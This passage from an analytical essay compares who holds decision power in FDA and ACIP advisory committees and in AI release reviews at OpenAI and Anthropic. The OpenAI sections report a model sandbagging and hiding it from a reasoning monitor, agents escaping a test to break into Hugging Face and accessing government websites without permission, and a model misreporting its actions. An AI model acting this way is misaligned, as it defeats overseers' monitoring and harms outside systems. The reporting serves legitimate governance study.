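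A senior FDA official made a fuller case against the committees in Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*. The official called them slow and costly, and complained that some members arrive without having read the papers. Companies work hard to choose who speaks in the public session, and the FDA has allowed many members with financial conflicts to take part. Zhang and colleagues partly answer these concerns, since they found no association between public speakers or conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA. But their study compares votes with the agency's decisions, so it doesn't show how members would have voted without the speakers.

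In the summer of 2025, the FDA also tried a different format, holding two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause. Medical experts and people who follow the agency criticised the panels as one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, president of the non-profit National Center for Health Research, was struck by their lack of nuance. An agency can get the answer it wants more directly by choosing panel members who already agree with it than by choosing how to word the question.

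An agency that controls the question can't be sure its advisers will answer it, as the cancer drug committee's meeting on 30 April 2026 seems to show. The committee was asked whether AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant gave patients a clinically meaningful benefit when doctors switched them to it early, at the first sign of a particular mutation. It voted 6–3 against camizestrant and 7–1 for a new use of another of the company's drugs. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director who attended, told McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, that members had become fixated on whether patients lived longer. The trial was not designed to detect that, and both sides had told them so. Singh thought a broader discussion of the trial's design would have been more useful.

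Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, left in May, and his temporary successors used the committees more. In July, a panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite limited evidence that they were safe or effective, a result that suited Kennedy's agenda (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* describes two other votes that summer. One committee voted 9–3 against a cell therapy from Capricor for heart disease in muscular dystrophy, and Capricor's chief executive did not rule out suing over the statistical analysis of its trial. The next day the committee voted 10–3 for RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, although FDA reviewers had written in the briefing documents that the main trial was "not interpretable". The FDA had set itself a deadline of 2 August for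 a decision on RP1, but the date passed without an announcement. The RP1 vote is useful evidence on how much the briefing matters, because the advisers rejected the conclusion of a very negative one by a wide margin, as advisers had rejected the favourable one on aducanumab.

### Vaccine advice that decides who pays

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has considered US vaccine policy before the CDC does, according to *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026). The FDA first decides whether a company may sell a vaccine. ACIP then weighs the research and recommends who should get it, and the CDC director takes that advice into account when making the official recommendation.

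As at the FDA, the experts on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advise and an official decides, but many other rules refer to what ACIP recommends. Most private health plans must cover a recommended vaccine without charging the patient, and the federal Vaccines for Children programme provides recommended vaccines to children who might otherwise go without. Some states let pharmacists give only vaccines the committee has recommended.

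These rules also affect what happens when a committee takes no action. The FDA can approve a drug even if its advisers never meet, but insurers have no duty to pay for a new vaccine if ACIP never votes on it.

Laws that tie insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations give the committee influence, but they also give politicians a stronger motive to choose its members. An FDA official who disagrees with an advisory committee's vote against a drug can approve it anyway, and the company can start selling it. An official who wants to change which vaccines insurers must cover gains much less by ignoring ACIP, and would do better with a committee that recommends the change.

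### Seventeen new appointments

The Health Secretary appoints ACIP's members, whereas Athens chose its councillors by lot so that no official could pick them. In June 2025, Kennedy removed all 17 members and began replacing them with his own choices. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". Its members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail, but this only partly answers him, because disclosure does not remove a conflict. To show that the committee was a rubber stamp, however, he would have needed to point to votes that the evidence did not support, not just to financial ties.

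Kennedy's supporters also argue that he did nothing unusual. Glasspool Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, point out that President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed two scientific committees in 2021 and appointed new members, and that a federal court rejected a challenge from the people he removed. Robert Malone is one of Kennedy's appointees and has an obvious interest. Still, the precedent suggests that replacing a whole committee is not unlawful in itself, which leaves the dispute over whom Kennedy chose and how he chose them.

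The critics' main objections concern expertise and haste. The newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, which opposes Kennedy's vaccine policy, says in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* that the government replaced all 17 members in about two days, without the usual search and vetting. It describes meetings where speakers presented evidence selectively, left out important context and made claims that did not fit the wider research. It also says that CDC scientists were not allowed to present their own data.

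Retsef Levi, who led the new committee's work on COVID-19 vaccines, gave a different account, quoted in tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. He said that members had done their best to follow the science and encourage debate about vaccine safety, despite constant hostility from medical organisations. The government's lawyers likewise attributed the changes to different interpretations of the data.

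None of these accounts is neutral. But the claim about the CDC's scientists, if right, is the most serious, because disagreements over interpretation are only useful if the members have seen the evidence. New members who heard the same presentations as their predecessors might have changed some votes. If someone also chose new presenters, the committee's independence would have meant less, whatever the members' qualifications.

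The new committee reopened recommendations that had long seemed settled. It voted against vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B and weakened the recommendation for COVID-19 shots. It had planned to raise more questions about COVID-19 vaccines in March 2026, and possibly to rework how the government makes vaccine policy, according to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026).

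The government bypassed the committee on the largest change, even though the committee had new members. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 16 to 10 without an ACIP vote. Government lawyers argued that the committee was "purely advisory" and that the United States recommended far more vaccines than other countries. They said President Trump had noticed this discrepancy and ordered a review in December, and that the CDC acted once the review was complete.

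### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, had sued with other medical groups. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. He suspended the January schedule, all the new committee's votes, and the appointment of 13 members.

Murphy held that the CDC could not change the schedule without ACIP, because Congress had written the committee into several laws on insurance and public health programmes. He also found that the government had given no adequate reason for dropping a process it had followed for decades. The FDA, by contrast, could legally approve aducanumab against its advisers' vote.

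His ruling on the appointments relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced. He accepted that many of the new members were experts in their own fields, but found that at most six of the 15 then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. Levi replied that he did not see how a judge was qualified to assess this. The worry is fair, because court review of scientists' credentials could in time become another way of choosing advisers. But if no court can review them, the balance requirement does little to restrain a minister who appoints every member.

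The government appealed only the ruling on the appointments, not those on the schedule and the committee's votes. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals judges sounded doubtful about Murphy's remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to address, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

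Another judge, William Kayatta, posed the difficulty as a hypothetical, according to Malone and Glasspool Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*. If the committee met the next day with all 13 blocked members and adopted exactly the recommendation the paediatricians wanted, he asked, would they still have suffered any injury? The paediatricians' lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

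That may not be enough legally, but the lawyer has a point about institutional design. A committee's members influence which questions come up and which evidence counts over many meetings, so one good recommendation is weak evidence about the others. A court that waits for a harmful vote would also have to judge the vote itself, which is harder than judging whether a vaccine committee has enough members who know about vaccines.

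### Working without the committee

ACIP has not met since December 2025. The old recommendations remain in force, so insurers must still cover the usual childhood vaccines. The Vaccines for Children programme still provides them, and the federal vaccine injury compensation scheme still includes them, as Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) explains. The groups that sued are therefore much better off with a committee that can't meet than with the one Kennedy appointed.

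The freeze works less well for new vaccines. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mFLUSIVA, the first flu vaccine to use mRNA, for people aged 50 and over, but ACIP could not recommend it. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, some patients have paid for it themselves. People over 65 on Medicare can get it free because Congress wrote flu vaccine coverage directly into the law. People aged 50 to 64 have to ask their insurer whether it is covered, though they can still get an ordinary flu shot free.

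Other organisations have taken over parts of the committee's job. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, has voluntarily promised that its members will keep covering every vaccine that ACIP has recommended, at no charge to patients, until the end of 2027. Physicians' groups have written their own advice on which vaccines adults should get in the autumn, and people may well listen to it. In a March 2026 poll that Reason quotes, 77% of respondents said they trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics, while about four in ten were confident that Kennedy was giving the public trustworthy health information.

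States are also relying less on federal recommendations, as KFF notes in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). By December 2025, eight states required insurers to cover more vaccines than the federal minimum. But state insurance law doesn't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, and their plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through a job. Neither a state nor a medical society can replace the legal duty to cover vaccines that came with ACIP's recommendations, though either can easily replace the advice itself.

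The White House has also turned to its own panel. In August 2026 Trump signed an order asking for a plan to split the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots and to re-examine the timing of childhood vaccines. The work went to a task force chaired by the director of the National Institutes of Health, whose members include the heads of the CDC and the FDA. Because these officials serve in the administration that wants the advice, the panel is much less independent than an outside committee. It was on course to miss its 8 November deadline, according to Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline*. KFF expected the order to have little immediate effect, given the court rulings and the states' growing independence.

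At the end of October the CDC asked for nominations to a new ACIP. The government's lawyer had told the appeal judges that any committee Kennedy appointed would end up back in court. In March Richard Hughes, a lawyer for the medical groups, had said the groups would challenge any committee that was not qualified and chosen through the proper process (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). The CDC has cancelled three meetings since the ruling. The next is scheduled for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

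## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's leaders choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises them on whether a new model is safe enough to launch. Kennedy could also choose the members of the vaccine committee, but the law made its advice hard for him to ignore, while OpenAI's leaders are free to ignore the group's advice.

The group dates from December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That version created both the group and a preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and they apply only to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds.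 A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well.

### A framework due for replacement

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, and OpenAI judged it by the April 2025 thresholds. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as launches. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this promise as a rewrite. By early December OpenAI had apparently not published a new version.

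The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, doesn't change who decides on a launch. It explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. For details of how OpenAI decides on a launch, it refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework.

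### From test scores to a recommendation

A review begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have a dangerous capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

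The scores inform this judgement but don't settle it. OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon:

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
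| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

A model that knows the answers can still score low by refusing dangerous questions, so the third column gives an upper limit on what the model knows. Astra crossed two of the four thresholds on raw scores and three with refusals counted. OpenAI used the higher count and treated Astra as High in biology, although it suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

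The Critical rating for cyberattacks took more judgement. It requires a model to attack well-defended systems successfully without human help. OpenAI's experts watched Astra do this to a browser and an operating system. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the Critical rating even though it could have used Irregular's result as an excuse for the lower one.

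All these tests assume that the model is trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, and it hid nothing when testers only mentioned that a monitor was watching. Still, this is a weakness in the evidence the process starts from, and the group can't correct it by reading the Capabilities Report more carefully.

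If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and how well it works, the risk that remains, and any important limits of the information. The group can then make one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and it recommends the launch.
- It needs further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
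- The safeguards are not sufficient, and it recommends stronger ones or different launch conditions.

None of these is a flat "no", and even the negative finding comes with a proposal for how to go ahead. Under the framework, the group should make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This gives the chief executive more to choose from than Oregon's voters had, but it also presupposes that some version of the launch would be safe enough, which the reviewers might doubt.

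OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### What Appendix B says

The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or someone he designates. That person decides whether to launch and can accept any remaining risk. In practice the rule is open, since a chief executive who makes all the final decisions can presumably change the plan too. The framework's introduction sounds more like a closed rule because it mentions only approving or rejecting recommendations.

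He can also decide without the group, even if it has made no recommendation. Appendix B clarifies that the group can't "filibuster", as US senators do when they block a bill by talking without end. The Athenian Assembly, by contrast, could not vote until the Council had passed a preliminary resolution.

There is a decent argument for this, since reviewers who could hold up a launch by asking for one more study would control it without ever having to say that it was unsafe. The delay could also be dangerous if the launch contained an urgent safety fix. But a chief executive who expects bad news can avoid hearing it, much as the FDA can by not calling a committee meeting. A rule that let him go ahead only after a fixed period, say ten days, would have prevented stalling without letting him skip the review.

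Elsewhere the framework is stricter, stating that High and Critical models "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before launch. The group is responsible for assessing whether they do. A chief executive who launched after a negative finding would seem to break this rule, but he could answer that he disagreed with the finding, or that he was accepting the remaining risk, as Appendix B allows.

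Leadership appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says the aim is to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Athenian councillors also served for a year, but they were chosen by lottery. Because terms at OpenAI are short, leadership can drop an awkward member by waiting a few months, without having to explain a dismissal. Members have probably thought about this, but there is no public evidence that it has affected a recommendation.

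The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so if members disagree, the chief executive may receive the view of one person, whom he or his delegate appointed. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. But a member who thinks the chair has underestimated a risk has no violation to report, and the framework has no equivalent of NASA's procedure for taking a dissent to the next level of authority.

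The group has little formal power. It could still have a lot of what Aghion and Tirole called real authority over a busy chief executive who can't evaluate virology tests or browser exploits. But the rules matter most when he badly wants to launch and the group objects, and Appendix B gives it no way to stop him.

### Deciding which models need a review

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group itself makes "the final determination". This makes it a gatekeeper, because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report or recommendation, and the chief executive may never learn that there was a decision to make. The group can also use this power to insist on reviewing a model that a product team would rather launch quietly.

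The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents for internal use that are a big enough advance. It covers smaller updates only if their capabilities jump unexpectedly, or if a change in how people can use the model makes the old reports outdated. Unclear cases are probably common, because staff could reasonably disagree about many improved versions of existing models.

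The Safety Advisory Group can't rule on a case that nobody brings to it. OpenAI had this problem with an earlier review body that had more formal power, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board had to approve either company's decision to deploy the most capable models, including GPT-4. There have been at least three disputes over whether it gave that approval.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then conceded that he was right.

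The journalist Keach Hagey describes the other two in her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he had not told Altman that.

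Toner was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so her account is not neutral. The Indian test is the best supported of the three cases because Microsoft confirmed it against its own interest. Hagey adds that the directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. The joint board could not use its power to refuse because Microsoft didn't ask for approval. The argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether a model needed review at all. The Safety Advisory Group can now settle that question, provided that someone refers it to the group.

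### The board committee and the attorneys general

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Under the framework, it gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have opposed the change. Instead they agreed to let it proceed on conditions, several of which concern safety:

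- The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the launch.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

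The second condition makes the committee much more powerful than the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can overrule the chief executive, who does not appoint it, even when every test result is below the threshold. The first chair under these terms was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

However, a launch does not need the committee's approval, so the committee has to learn of a problem in time to act. Its information comes largely from the leaders it oversees, as Moore's came from the managers at Marshall. The framework does not require those leaders to tell the committee when they overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and it gives the group no direct way to report to the committee. The committee may demand any report it considers necessary, so it can still find out if it asks the right questions.

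How often the committee uses its powers is unknown. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a launch to be delayed until safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, mentions the committee's oversight again and says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If the word "may" is deliberate, this is looser than Appendix B, which has the group review every launch the framework covers.

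### The pause before GPT-6 Astra

For Critical cyber capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. Astra was the first test of this rule.

OpenAI announced its partial pause of internal work on Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had already suspended some training for two weeks after its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

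OpenAI paused only part of the work, while its framework seems to require a halt. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies only until it has specified Critical-level safeguards, that it specified them within days, and that the rating was still provisional in August. Outsiders can't fully judge this defence, because the detailed safeguards in the published framework are for the High level. The company had to write the Critical-level standard while it was waiting to resume work, which is a bad time to decide how strict it should be.

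The pause still caused great expense and research delays, according to OpenAI. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Leadership could have chosen a much cheaper response if it had wanted the review to change nothing.

### Who approved the release

OpenAI's public account of who approved Astra's launch is one sentence in the system card, which is very short for such a large decision. OpenAI writes there that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

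The sentence seems to mean that the group and leadership agreed, but it would also be true if the group had asked for more safeguards and leadership had disagreed. OpenAI doesn't name the group's chair or the person who made the final decision, who could have been Altman or a delegate. It also doesn't say whether the members were unanimous, whether they attached conditions, or whether the board's committee reviewed the launch. OpenAI had promised in August that government agencies would test the model, and the US government had already played a part in the launch of GPT-5.6, but the sentence doesn't mention any role for officials.

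The date of the recommendation is also missing. It could matter because OpenAI was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers when it announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card of 3 September includes the new attacks OpenAI found and the countermeasures against them. The UK's AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it succeeds. The institute had too little time for in-depth testing and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent.

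Testing never really ends, so unfinished tests don't make the launch premature. But a group advising in late August would have seen less evidence than one advising on 2 September. If the group approved the launch before the red-teaming results came in, someone should have asked for its advice again once they arrived.

The review process as a whole delayed Astra's release, increased monitoring and restricted its most advanced cyber functions. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the Safety Advisory Group, because the engineers, the chief executive and the recent embarrassment over Hugging Face could each have led to much the same plan.

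### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for the time being. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two points, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it was not good enough at telling them what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but Jain said that training a model to keep going when a task gets difficult can also make it more likely to overstep its limits.

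This is the clearest public case of OpenAI stopping a launch over safety, but even less is known about how it made the decision. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the concerns came from the company's researchers. Jain announced and explained the decision. Neither news report mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the board's committee or the chief executive's part in the decision.

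It isn't clear whether the decision went through the Preparedness Framework. Overstepping permission is not one of the dangerous capabilities the framework tracks, but it does count as a possible failure of safeguards, because one way to argue that a highly capable model is safe is to show that it reliably follows instructions. So the Safety Advisory Group may have found the safeguards insufficient, or the safety staff may have applied their own standard and stopped the model before it reached the group. In the second case, the most effective gatekeeping at OpenAI happened outside the body the framework set up to do it.

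The timing also makes the case hard to interpret. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Holding back an update was also easier than holding back a new generation, since customers could go on using the first Astra. A chief executive in this position might well have wanted to wait whatever his reviewers said. If so, the researchers supplied the evidence but did not have to overcome any resistance from him.

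### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other people to run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

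The two sides disagree mainly about the word "disbanded". Neither disputes that different senior people within existing teams now handle the different risks. According to Constantin, nobody seems to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. Constantin concludes that no single team now has a full view of the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain, as head of safety, has that view, though the job includes many other duties.

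Under the new arrangement, a cyber specialist works with the engineers building cyber safeguards, and so probably learns about problems sooner than one in a separate team would. But the same closeness can make it harder to tell those engineers that their safeguards don't work. The arrangement also leaves fewer people whose job is to consider the risks together, which Ziosi and colleagues already saw as a weak point across the industry. Specialists who each assess one risk could miss, for example, that a model's skill at hacking matters more if the model can also evade monitoring.

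Nobody has said publicly who recommended the change or who approved it. Appendix B makes leadership responsible for providing resources to implement the framework, so a reorganisation would not need the Safety Advisory Group's consent. It is also unclear who now compiles the Capabilities Report. In May, OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to its governance framework, but the August statement mentioned only the research leaders and Jain. The reorganisation came about a week before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the group was probably relying on a new arrangement when it reviewed OpenAI's most dangerous model yet. The cautious rating suggests the specialists could still report unwelcome findings.

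Outsiders may soon supply some of the evidence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. That same week, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in a case brought by Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the state's safety conditions a year earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get access to unreleased models, training data and responsible staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. The assessment reports are to be public, so the board's committee will be able to read some evidence that did not come through the chief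 executive. However, OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed with each of them what to study.

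## Release review at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon

Anthropic's chief executive makes release decisions together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic has no committee like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations for OpenAI's chief executive to decide on.

### Who decides at Anthropic

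Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on internal models that add significant new risks. It has to explain in each report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

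Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer review the draft and the comments, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting launch. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

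Passing on the criticism is a good rule, because it makes a warning less likely to be lost before it reaches the top, as happened before the Challenger launch. Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who would probably notice if a serious objection had been left out. But the directors normally get the file only after the decision has been made.

If both signatures are necessary, the officer has a veto, which no member of OpenAI's group has. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy what happens when the two disagree, or who appoints the officer. The veto is a weaker check if the chief executive can replace the officer.

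The report is also not tied to a particular launch, and Anthropic can release a model between reports. But if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the new risks.

### When the board has to agree

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. A veto makes sense here because every company could make the same argument about the others.

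However, the policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a "major role". It will probably be the people who draft and approve the report. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the directors' approval. The chief executive and the officer therefore have some control over whether the veto meant to restrain them applies.

They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In the July version, it clarified its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Under the clarification, steady or slowing progress does not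 count as acceleration, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress may well stay steady. This is reasonable, but crossing the threshold is also one of the triggers for compulsory outside review, so the people whose work would be reviewed can propose a definition that postpones the review.

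### Outside reviewers

Outside review is required only if a model has crossed that threshold and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand a review, and the reviewers need its approval. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes that the outside review will eventually be finished before the board's review begins, but has not committed to this.

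The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not use its new power on the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time. According to the table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own AI model, did review the misalignment assessment. That review may well catch errors, but it is hardly independent.

Anthropic has sometimes invited outside review when it didn't have to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI, examined the company's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) saw an unredacted copy, received a revised version on 3 March and published reviews of both versions on 12 March.

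METR then reviewed the first Risk Report's section on automated research. It saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. An ordinary reader could therefore not have checked it fully. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on such evidence.

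METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. If the review prompted those changes, it had a real effect. But the review came out in May, when the models it covered were already in use.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the default was to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

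In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund set out the company's two main reasons. First, a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Second, if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to very costly safeguards or a pause, the people assessing it have an incentive not to declare it.

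The second reason is more relevant to the design of a review. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a strict standard leads the developer to provide better evidence. At Anthropic the developer and the authority are the same company, so a strict standard can instead create pressure to skew the evidence. The old commitment was also less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely.

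They still see a drawback, because breaking the old commitment would have attracted a lot of public attention, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the launch anyway will attract less. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They would have liked Anthropic to require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which would be an easy way to involve the directors.

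Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits the company with admitting the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies to reach future agreements with each other and with governments.

Both criticisms can be right. The company kept its existing safeguards, so the change did not immediately affect how well it protected its models. But it gave up a standard that outsiders could have held it to later.

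Anthropic still promises to delay a model that meets its automated-research threshold if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures. These are the situations in which a delay would harm it least. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

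Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on the day the new policy took effect, though there is no public sign that the two events were connected. Beforehand, the company held a 24-hour alignment review to make sure that Mythos would not damage the company's systems. It was Anthropic's first such review before putting a model into wide internal use.

In later tests, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These results led to the restricted release in April.

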